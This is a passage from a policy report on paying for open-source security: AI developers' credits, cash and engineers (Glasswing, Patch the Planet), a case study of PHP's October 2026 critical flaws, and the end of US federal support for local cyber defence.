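Contracts work well where a few large users know what they depend on, but they poorly suit the lower part of a dependency chain like Airflow's. If 200 companies each signed a contract with the maintainers of each of 700 packages, they would need 140,000 contracts. If the companies and maintainers each signed with a common fund instead, they would need only 900. Most of the 700 packages are also too small a part of any company's product to justify the legal work, and if one company did sign, the other 199 could benefit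 without paying.

So the stronger case is for subsidy at the bottom of the chain and contracts at the top, with grants that help projects move from subsidy to contracts. Alpha-Omega's funding for RubyGems gave some of this help. Besides the audit, it paid for accounts that let companies manage who may publish their packages, which Ruby Central sees as a step towards features it could charge for. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may open another route, because it allows voluntary programmes that attest to the security of open-source software. OSI wants the foundations that support projects to be able to sell these attestations. A router maker that must check its components anyway might well buy one, and the fee would help pay for the maintenance that the attestation describes.

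## Judging what AI developers give in credits, access and cash

In April 2026 Anthropic promised defenders up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash. A dollar of credit usually costs the giver less than a dollar of cash and often does less for the recipient, so the two sums can't simply be added together. Cash can pay for anything, including a maintainer's salary, while credits pay only for the giver's own models. Developers also give early access to models that are not on general sale, and they lend or hire engineers to check and fix code.

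### What a credit is worth

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), recipients may use credits only for the approved project, and may not sell them, pass them on or exchange them for cash.

Suppose a developer gives a software foundation $1 million in credits, and the foundation spends $600,000 of them on scans. The foundation would have bought $100,000 of those scans anyway, and it values the other $500,000 at 40 cents on the dollar, so the gift is worth $300,000 to it. If running the model costs the developer 30 per cent of the list price, the extra scans cost it $150,000. The developer also loses the $100,000 in sales, so the gift costs it $250,000 in all.

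Each free scan costs the developer more if its computers are already at capacity, because the scan then displaces a paying customer. The benefit may also be higher, because the foundation's valuation doesn't include the benefit to everyone else who uses its software. A scan for which the foundation would pay little can be worth a great deal to the public, provided somebody fixes the problems it finds.

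The developer giving the credits also sets their list price. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes. After the free credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so $100 million would cover 4 trillion tokens of reading or 800 billion of writing. *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* reports that OpenAI has subsidised 20 trillion tokens for running its own code scanner on private and open-source code. That gift would be worth $500 million at Anthropic's reading price, but $20 million at $1 per million tokens.

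### Who got access to Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. Ten are large companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The eleventh is the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Claude Mythos Preview. The ten companies could have paid for their own scans, so their credits probably replaced some of what they would have spent themselves. But they couldn't have bought the model elsewhere, because Anthropic was not selling it to the public. For these companies, the gift's additionality (what would not have happened without it) is mainly the access.

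Of the cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which said the money would help fund build systems and security processes, among other things. Anthropic has made other cash gifts, including $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*). Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF also manage the $12.5 million industry pool, to which Anthropic contributed, so anyone adding up Anthropic's gifts should check that the $2.5 million is separate from its contribution to the pool.

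In June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many needed free credits. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, all in credits, for organisations that help secure open-source projects. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, and Glasswing members are moving into one of those tiers.

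Access can also disappear. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. An organisation that relied on either model for its repairs would have needed a substitute, which its credits for the suspended model would not have covered.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is the most useful because it counts repairs. Mozilla owns the code and employs people who can change it.

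The figures for open-source software come mainly from scans that Anthropic ran itself, so they don't measure what the partners' credits bought. By 22 May the model had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

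Maintainers have patched flaws at a steady pace of about three a day since then. The number patched, across all severity levels, rose from 97 on 22 May to 421 by late August and 629 on 2 November. New reports averaged about 21 a day. At three patches a day, patching the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take about four years, though some will prove to be false alarms.

Anthropic's November figures show that security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. The difference of about 4,100 overstates the number of repairs still to come, because confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports sent by either route.

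Outsiders have found problems in the published data. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed entries when the company's headline figure was 421. Timing may explain some of the gap, because Anthropic names the affected project in the ledger only after a flaw's disclosure period ends. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of one set of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. At least 18 flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count.

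The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, so it publishes a digital fingerprint of each ledger entry, which lets outsiders check later that it has not altered the finding. These fingerprints don't help outsiders check the tens of thousands of candidates that never reach the ledger, or the partners' total of 10,000.

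### OpenAI's move from credits to engineers

In 2023, OpenAI started a $1 million fund that made grants in increments of $10,000, as credits or cash. By March 2025, the fund had received over a thousand applications and supported 28 projects, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). OpenAI then added small grants given only as credits.

In February 2026 OpenAI committed $10 million in credits, alongside a scheme that gives approved defenders access to more capable or less restricted models (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The first credits went to the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). The choice is sensible because such firms can tell real flaws from false alarms, but volunteer maintainers benefit only if the firms also help with repairs.

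Patch the Planet, launched in June as part of OpenAI's wider cyber-defence programme, Daybreak, pays for that help. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) states that the company is funding expert researchers to work directly with maintainers. The maintainers first tell the researchers what their project needs. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers from Trail of Bits then reproduce each flaw, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write patches in the form the maintainers prefer. Each project gets a week of an engineer's time and six months of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium subscription.

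The opening sprint took 25 engineers five days, or 125 days of work. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 merged patches across 19 projects. Some of the patches added tests or tools instead of fixing flaws. By early November, the tracker on Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* showed the totals below, which are listed with Anthropic's totals for open-source software.

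| | Patch the Planet | Anthropic's open-source scans |
|---|---|---|
| Projects or codebases | 72 | 680 |
| Issues or flaws reported | 2,055 | 5,087 |
| Fixed upstream | 472 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 23% | 12% |

The comparison favours Patch the Planet, because its maintainers apply to take part and agree the scope beforehand. Its issues may also be less serious on average. Still, this result is what we would expect if paid engineers speed up repairs. Even with their help, 1,376 issues still had no patch, so a week per project is often too short. One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits praised the findings but expected to need "a while to get through them all".

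OpenAI's largest commitment, $1 billion in credits, came in September. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* reports that local governments, water systems, community banks and open-source maintainers are among the priority groups. But registering interest guarantees neither funding nor access. In August OpenAI had put its credits and direct support for open-source security at $17 million, without separating the two. The $1 billion is therefore a maximum, and its value will depend on how much credit defenders use and how many flaws they fix with it.

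### Google and Microsoft

Google began giving open-source projects computing and staff time before the newer AI companies became security donors. Since 2016, its OSS-Fuzz service has tested their code for free by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI repair tool, and said it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over the previous six months. Researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes the company's cash contribution, a share of the $12.5 million pool.

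GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, pays its $10,000 security grants in stages, according to its *What 50 open source projects taught us about security in the AI era*. A project receives $6,000 during the training and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, six and twelve months later. It also gets credits for Microsoft's cloud service. The later payments give maintainers a reason to keep up the new practices, and the check-ins let GitHub see whether they have. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes this as linking money to verified security outcomes.

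Microsoft and GitHub's pilot with six projects, codenamed MDASH, shows how much work a donor can save maintainers. Wolf and Cochran report thousands of raw AI findings, compared with 99 checked reports. Suppose there were 3,000 raw findings that each take an hour to assess, and that a checked report takes three hours. Maintainers would need 3,000 hours to assess all the raw findings, well over a year of full-time work for one person, but 297 hours for the 99 reports.

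### Paying for discovery without paying for repair

Daniel Stenberg ended curl's paid bug bounty in January 2026 because low-quality AI-generated reports were overwhelming the project. Bounties reward people for finding flaws, and with AI it took almost no effort to submit something that looked like one. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Poireault that the problem changed in the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders stronger models. Maintainers began to receive large numbers of genuine findings. Stenberg now sees value in AI tools, although Garrity notes that only one of five findings Mythos reported in curl proved to be a vulnerability.

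Even accurate reports take time to handle. The Linux security list received duplicates, and OpenSSL's inbox grew from nine messages a month to 70. At two hours a message, and not counting time spent writing patches, the OpenSSL team's work would have risen from 18 hours a month to 140, which is nearly a full-time job.

Varun Badhwar, chief executive of the security company Endor Labs, said in June that maintainers had patched fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of validated open-source flaws found in recent months. He gave the figure in the Linux Foundation's announcement of Akrites, the shared repair group that his company helped found, but didn't say how he had calculated it. Anthropic's figure for the share patched was similar in late May, at 6 per cent, but had doubled by November, so Badhwar's figure is probably out of date.

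Glasswing's $4 million in cash would pay for less than half the work of fixing all 5,087 reported flaws. If a fix takes two days and an engineer costs $200,000 for 220 working days, as in the earlier example about audits, the work would cost roughly $9.2 million. False alarms would lower that figure and difficult repairs would raise it. Apache and the Linux Foundation also will not spend all of the cash on those flaws. On these assumptions, another $5 million in cash would help the maintainers more than another $50 million in scanning credits.

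Anthropic acknowledged in May that its model was adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem", and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. In June it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and patching is one of three aims of the August fund. But the fund gives credits, which recipients can use to draft patches but not to pay the people who have to review them.

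### Whether developers owe the money

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. AI developers should therefore help pay for repairs, because their products make attacks cheaper. Anthropic itself wrote that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of exploiting a flaw. A developer that sells such a model collects the revenue, while hospitals and maintainers bear much of the added risk. A charge on developers can correct this kind of externality.

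The comparison with pollution is imperfect. Anthropic did not write the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in the operating system OpenBSD, and an attacker might eventually have discovered it without AI. In June, the company also expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months. But each rival could use the same excuse, just as each factory on a river could say that the water would be dirty without it, so the expected arrival of rival models is a better reason to charge every developer than to charge none.

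AI developers can reply that they are volunteers offering help nobody else could give. Automated tools had run one faulty line in the video software FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem before Mythos found it. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, argues that maintainers need free access because advanced security tools have long been a luxury for organisations with large budgets. These points strongly support giving maintainers access, but they give weaker support for leaving the resulting work to unpaid people. A developer that volunteers to scan a project can also choose how many reports to send and whether to include a patch.

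The gifts are also good for business. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced both the $35 million fund and Mythos scans for paying business customers. OpenAI's grant terms let it use recipients' names in its promotional material, and the banks and security companies now trying its models are likely customers. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026), Glasswing's June expansion came a day after Anthropic revealed that it had filed for a possible stock-market listing, following a $65 billion funding round. The $4 million in cash is about one dollar for every $16,000 raised in that round.

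A developer's commercial motive can affect which work gets done, even though it doesn't make a patch any worse, because finding thousands of flaws advertises a model better than paying a maintainer for a year. Other funders should therefore expect developers to give generously toward finding flaws, and should ask them for cash or engineers in negotiations.

### Pledges, a levy or a legal duty

Voluntary pledges take effect quickly. Glasswing's partners were using Mythos within weeks, whereas a law would have taken years. But a company can end a pledge when its finances or priorities change, and its rivals can give nothing and still benefit from safer software.

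Britain faced a similar problem with gambling companies, which used to donate to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Some gave as little as £1 a year. In April 2025 the government replaced the donations with a compulsory levy of between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what the companies win from customers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that perhaps 3 per cent of the money a company makes each time someone uses a model could go to the government. He was suggesting a response to job losses, but a similar levy could pay software maintainers. If AI developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million, 25 times Glasswing's cash donations.

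A levy on revenue would miss developers who release models for anyone to download and earn little from them. One country's levy might also miss foreign companies, and developers might cut their voluntary gifts in response. A competent body would have to spend the money. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation that brings together companies and governments might be the best home for large security projects in the medium term. Levy income would let such an organisation hire people for several years at a time.

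The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specifically make them pay for repairs to other people's software. A narrower duty could require anyone who sends maintainers AI-generated findings in bulk to check each finding, remove duplicates and offer a tested patch. Maintainers should be able to waive this duty, since some have asked Anthropic for unchecked findings. Small senders should be exempt, because a student who finds one serious flaw and cannot write the patch should still report it.

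Developers could still give access voluntarily under a levy and a reporting duty. Lawmakers can collect cash from every developer, but they would struggle to specify in advance which unreleased model a browser maker will need next month. Until lawmakers act, a foundation that is offered credits can set its own terms. For every hundred bug reports, for example, it could require the developer to also pay for 200 days of work by an engineer the maintainers choose.

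## A worked case: PHP before and after the flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages as visitors request them. About 70 per cent of websites use it, and nobody owns it. It has had nearly every kind of help described so far, including a government-funded audit, an industry grant, access to restricted AI models and engineers from OpenAI's Patch the Planet. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency repairs for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. They had seen the first signs of one of the flaws two years earlier.

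### Who pays for PHP

The PHP Foundation raises money and pays developers, who wrote about 42 per cent of the changes to PHP's core in 2025. But the Foundation says in its report for that year that it does not govern the language or control the community's decisions about it. A separate security team handles reports of flaws. Some of its members are volunteers and others work for the Foundation, according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*.

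| | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated | $712,484 | $478,767 | $683,550 | $730,534 |
| Received after fees | $622,211 | $418,669 | $600,440 | $645,191 |
| Spent | $133,285 | $275,181 | $635,487 | $784,376 |

In 2025 the Foundation chose to spend about $139,000 more than it received to keep its developers. Over the whole period it received about $458,000 more than it spent, so it could run the same deficit for a little over three more years.

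Donations rose in 2025 even though the number of donors fell substantially, to 536. The largest donors included Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and JetBrains, which makes programming tools and also paid for the Foundation's executive director. Companies can become members for $12,000, $24,000 or $100,000 a year, according to the PHP Foundation. Fourteen more members at the lowest rate would have closed the 2025 gap, even after fees. Because so many businesses rely on PHP, the gap looks like the result of ordinary free-riding.

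Elizabeth Barron, the executive director, said in Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) that she was the only full-time employee and that the Foundation had 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Its entire 2025 spending would pay for about four engineers at the $200,000 each assumed in earlier examples. The Foundation says that the Windows version of PHP would have no maintainer without Shivam Mathur, who made 95 per cent of the changes to the tools that build it.

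### The audit and the grants

The Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned PHP's first external security audit in years, and the security firm Quarkslab spent two months on it in 2024. The results came out in April 2025. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* lists 27 issues, 17 of which affected security, and says that PHP's developers dealt with all of them. The Foundation rated three issues as high severity, while Quarkslab's summary, preserved by Openwall, listed two.

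The auditors examined only the most critical components because they lacked money to cover more. The Foundation's announcement does not list these components, so it does not show whether they included the code that later failed. Even so, the audit led a developer to notice the problem while fixing one of the issues that Quarkslab had reported. A wider audit might have shown how dangerous the problem was, but PHP's developers already knew that it existed.

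The German agency's fund also paid for 530 hours of work on streams, the part of PHP that reads and writes files and network connections. The work improved encrypted connections and error handling, among other things. This upkeep was useful, but it took less than a third of one person's working year and did not involve the code behind the October flaws.

In May 2026 Alpha-Omega gave the PHP Foundation a grant for a six-month, full-time security post. The Foundation chose Volker Dusch, a release manager for PHP 8.5, who took leave from his job at a software company. His tasks included planning how to fund the work after the grant ended. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to help the security team with reports. In September the grant also paid for a short-term post for Daniel Scherzer, to fix weaknesses that do not count as vulnerabilities (Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the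 Ecosystem Security Team*).

Barnes (2026) reports in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that Calif, the security firm that had also confirmed the OpenSSL bug, found a way to attack PHP in August and emailed Dusch to ask for an urgent meeting. The timing was lucky, because the post had not existed four months earlier, and a six-month post that began in May would end in November.

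### Two years with a known problem

PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data in memory and later use it as if it were complete. On servers with one common setup, an attacker could exploit this to run code without logging in. In the second, related flaw, PHP could keep using memory from an earlier request after a fatal error.

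The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the memory-limit problem stayed open after 2024. The security team developed several possible repairs, but each had a serious drawback. One would have broken existing programs, another could have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third required changes to many extensions, the add-ons that outsiders write for PHP. The team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. Few people knew this part of PHP well enough to help, and they had other duties. Nobody had found a practical attack, so the team put problems with a clear impact first. Work on the repair stopped and restarted for months.

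AI-assisted research ended the uncertainty. Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 through Patch the Planet. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a working attack that used the problem from 2024, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Over the following weeks, the security company Wiz and then OpenAI found more ways to attack PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits Calif's success partly to AI.

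The repair then became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. Several people worked on it full-time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. The team planned to release it on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report.

Fixing bugs with known attacks first is less reasonable now than it was in 2024, because a bug that nobody can exploit this year may be easy to exploit with next year's models. A project can allow for this by setting a deadline to fix each bug that corrupts memory, whether or not anyone has found an attack.

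### The leak and the attacks

The flaws stayed secret until the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their catalogue numbers began circulating online with an exaggerated severity score. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. It did not publish at once because the makers of Linux systems were still preparing their packages, and many users would have had no easy way to update (Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*). That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread. Another security company, watchTowr, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, according to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*.

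Chainguard, the company behind the Athena repair scheme, also released repairs before the agreed time. Dan Lorenc, its chief executive, said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports do not hold up. The dispute matters because an early patch protects those who receive it but gives attackers a clue to use against everyone else. If attackers already had a working method, the clue did little additional harm.

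InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. Barron told Reuters that the Foundation had no evidence that anyone had successfully exploited them before they became public. Both accounts can be true, because the attempt Amazon recorded may have failed.

Government websites across Europe went offline on 21 October while their operators rushed to install the patches. Some operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP.

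Cloudflare reported millions of attempted attacks, but few successful ones have been made public. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the best-documented case. Attackers with suspected links to China searched the internet for one make of firewall and found about 19,000 with exposed management pages. They narrowed the list to 240 targets in four countries and took full control of 25 servers, three of them on a network affiliated with the US government. Traces on the attackers' systems suggest that they used AI tools to prepare the attack.

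Those firewalls contained PHP 8.0.30. The October release fixed only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so the firewalls' maker had to either adapt the fix to 8.0.30 or move its product to a newer version. Many of its customers probably did not know that their firewalls contained PHP.

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known breaches does not show that it did, because the rush to patch and take sites offline may have kept the number small. Some victims may also not have noticed yet.

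### What had changed by December

Serious flaws kept appearing after the emergency. In late October the Foundation left the fix for a third, related flaw to a routine release because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). By 19 November PHP was preparing critical updates for a flaw, probably the same one, that had been public for four weeks (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). PHP repaired seven critical flaws in November, according to PHP Architect's *PHP's November security release*.

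The Foundation had grown from 11 contractors in January to 14 in October and was recruiting for 2027. *2027 Applications for Contractors are Open* (Barron, 2026) lists security as the first need, then code review and, further down, parts of PHP that nobody maintains. Applications closed on 20 October, the day of the leak, so the publicity came too late to attract many candidates.

The security team had begun changing its rules so that it could decide by majority. On 21 October the Foundation described this work as ongoing, so the new rules were not yet complete when the patches came out.

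The Foundation used its account of the emergency to ask companies that depend on PHP to pay for security. Its 2026 financial accounts will show how many did, and Open Collective's *PHP Foundation*, a public ledger, already lists each donation. Supporters were still making the case for funding in late November, when PHP Architect's podcast *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks* credited the Foundation's funding with having PHP ready. That credit is fair for the ten weeks after Calif's report, when paid staff could drop other work, but much less fair for the two years before.

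The people doing the work doubt that there are enough of them. Barron called PHP "incredibly underfunded" and said proposed code changes had nearly doubled in a year while the number of contributors had not. Daubois reported that between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, but still had a backlog.

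### Money or authority

More money would have helped with some of these failures and done little for others.

| What went wrong | What money could do | What needed a rule or a duty |
|---|---|---|
| The audit covered only part of PHP | Pay for the rest | Nothing |
| The repair stalled after 2024 | Pay people to build and test each option | A deadline, and a vote if the team disagrees |
| Companies revealed the flaws early | Very little | Written terms for advance notice, which anyone who breaks them loses |
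| Firewalls kept an old version of PHP | Pay for patches to old versions | A duty on the maker to install them |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose part of the missing duty on the firewall maker if it sells in the EU. But the Act's repair rules start only in December 2027 and will mostly not cover firewalls already sold.

The stalled repair is the hardest failure to attribute to one cause. The Foundation blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources. The quick progress after August does not show which mattered more, because the working attack changed the priorities at the same time as more people joined.

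Money could have made the choice easier. The team feared breaking extensions, and an extra engineer could have tested each repair on the most popular ones and measured the damage. But few people understand PHP's memory management, and a newcomer might need a year to learn it, so a grant in 2024 would have helped most by paying an existing specialist to drop other duties.

A voting rule would have cost almost nothing and could have produced a decision in 2024. But a narrow majority might vote to release a repair that breaks many websites, whose owners would then put off updating, so the rule and the testing work best together.

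The potential savings are large compared with the budget. If 10,000 organisations each spent one day of an engineer's time on the October emergency, at about $900 a day, it cost them about $9 million, more than eleven times what the Foundation spent in 2025. An earlier repair would have saved only part of that, because the organisations would still have had to install it, but most could have done so as part of a routine update.

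Donors cannot simply buy the authority that was missing. JetBrains has a seat on the Foundation's board as a platinum sponsor, the $100,000 level, according to *Roman Pronskiy Leaves The PHP Foundation Board and Brent Roose Joins* (Barron, 2026). But the board does not govern PHP, and the security team runs itself. A funder can still attach a condition to its money. It might offer to pay for a specialist for two years if the security team agrees to vote on any memory-corrupting bug that has gone 60 days without an agreed repair. The security team itself would have to accept that condition, because the Foundation cannot accept it on the team's behalf.

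## Funding state and local cyber defence in the United States

The October patches for PHP protected only the servers where someone installed them, and in a small American county the person responsible may work part-time. Darby (2026), Tennessee's chief information officer, told Congress in *State and Local Cybersecurity* that some local governments relied on part-time or shared staff to run systems that support emergency services. Several did not monitor their computers for attacks and had no formal plan for responding to one.

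The United States has about 90,000 local governments, including counties, towns, school districts and water authorities. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a pump controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, probably by using its default password, and staff had to switch to manual operation. Changing a password costs almost nothing, but somebody has to know that the controller exists and is reachable from the internet.

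Local offices exchange data with state systems for courts, elections and emergency calls, so the security of their shared network depends largely on its least protected member. Tennessee has no legal duty to defend its local governments, but Darby said the state chose to because risk in one jurisdiction creates risk for all.

### Free services and a billion dollars in grants

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is a membership body for state and local governments, run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) subsidised its services for 21 years. Members' dues fund similar centres for private industries, but the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states' access to critical cyber resources* explains that local governments got free membership because they cannot raise their rates to cover security costs.

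The Center for Internet Security's guide to federal grants, *State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program (SLCGP)*, listed the free services, including a security operations centre staffed around the clock, a filter that blocks known malicious websites, and a team to help after an attack. Members also reported what they saw, so that others could block an address that attackers had used against one county.

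Accounts differ on what this cost. Cybersecurity Dive puts the annual agreement with DHS at $48.5 million, including money for an election-security group. Others give $27 million, which probably covers only MS-ISAC's core services. MS-ISAC has close to 19,000 members, so the larger sum comes to about $2,550 per member.

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, created by the 2021 infrastructure law, gave states about $1 billion over four years. States had to pass at least 80 per cent of this to local governments, as money or, if the local governments agreed, as services. Recipients also had to contribute a share of the cost, known as the match, which rose every year.

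| Round | State and local grants | Recipient's share of the cost | Match needed for a $60,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | $185 million | 10% | $6,667 |
| Fiscal 2023 | $374.9 million | 20% | $15,000 |
| Fiscal 2024 | $279.9 million | 30% | $25,714 |
| Fiscal 2025 | $91.7 million | 40% | $40,000 |

The shares are for a state applying alone. Groups of applicants paid ten percentage points less. The last two amounts come from FEMA's *DHS Announces $279.9 million in Grant Funding for the Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and CISA's *DHS Launches Over $100 Million in Funding to Strengthen Communities' Cyber Defenses*. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, handles the payments, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, provides the expertise.

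The rising match is meant to prepare local governments to pay for their own cyber defence, but a town that starts with no computer staff may still have none by the fourth year. An official in North Dakota told StateScoop that participation there was very good overall, but that the growing match had made it untenable for many local governments.

### How both supports came to an end

The two programmes depended on different decisions in Washington, but both ran out on the same day.

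| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | DHS withdraws about $1 million, which in effect closes MS-ISAC's election-security group |
| March 2025 | DHS withdraws another $10 million, and CIS starts spending about $1 million a month of its own |
| June 2025 | MS-ISAC introduces paid membership |
| August 2025 | DHS bars states and localities from spending cyber grants on MS-ISAC membership |
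| 30 September 2025 | MS-ISAC's federal funding ends, and the grant programme's legal authority lapses |
| 17 November 2025 | The House passes the PILLAR Act to renew the grant programme |
| 14 February to 23 March 2026 | A lapse in DHS funding shuts FEMA's grant systems |
| 8 June 2026 | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill to restore MS-ISAC's funding |
| 16 June 2026 | FEMA lets recipients buy individual MS-ISAC services with grant money |

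The March cut took half of MS-ISAC's remaining budget for the year, according to the Washington Examiner. The Center for Internet Security covered the gap from 6 March but said in its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* that the services would stop at the end of September unless members paid.

When the agreement ended, a CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was directing local governments to the grant programme to offset their new costs. But the August rule had already barred them from spending grants on the membership fee, and the programme was in its final round.

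Congress revived the grant programme's legal authority in November 2025 through a stopgap spending law that ran until the end of January 2026. It then apparently extended the authority until the end of September, which would explain why Colin Ahern, New York's security director, still called the programme's expiry "imminent" when he testified alongside Darby in May. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) dates the expiry to September 2025. The difference between these expiry dates matters little to a county, because the extensions brought no new round of grants.

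States could lose access even to money they had already been awarded. Hoffman (2026), in *FEMA Grants Outcomes and Non-Disaster Grants System Status*, told states that they could request payments again from 23 March, after 37 days without access. But until DHS got its funding back, FEMA had staff to support only three programmes, for border policing, the football World Cup and defence against drones (FEMA, 2026), so a county with a question about its cyber grant had to wait.

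FEMA's June bulletin softened the August rule. StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can't be used on 'bundled' services* reports that recipients could now use grants to buy individual services from MS-ISAC, but not to pay a membership fee covering several. FEMA said it could not match the fee to the cost of each service. The Center for Internet Security has since announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that grants can pay for membership too. This removes the main obstacle, but only for grant money left over from earlier rounds.

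### A smaller CISA

CISA would have had to take over much of MS-ISAC's work while it was itself shrinking. The agency has lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, mostly senior career officials, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026). Five of its ten regional directors were acting directors in June 2026. CISA also helps run Gold Eagle and pays for the CVE catalogue, so local governments compete with national programmes for its remaining staff's time.

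Warner is a Virginia Democrat and a critic of the administration. Losing a third of the staff also doesn't by itself prove that services fell by a third. Warner asked CISA how many scans, assessments and incident responses it had provided in each region every year since 2023, and how quickly it had responded. Those figures would be much better evidence of any decline in services than the headcount. CISA was making about 200 job offers at the time, and Warner asked how many were for regional posts.

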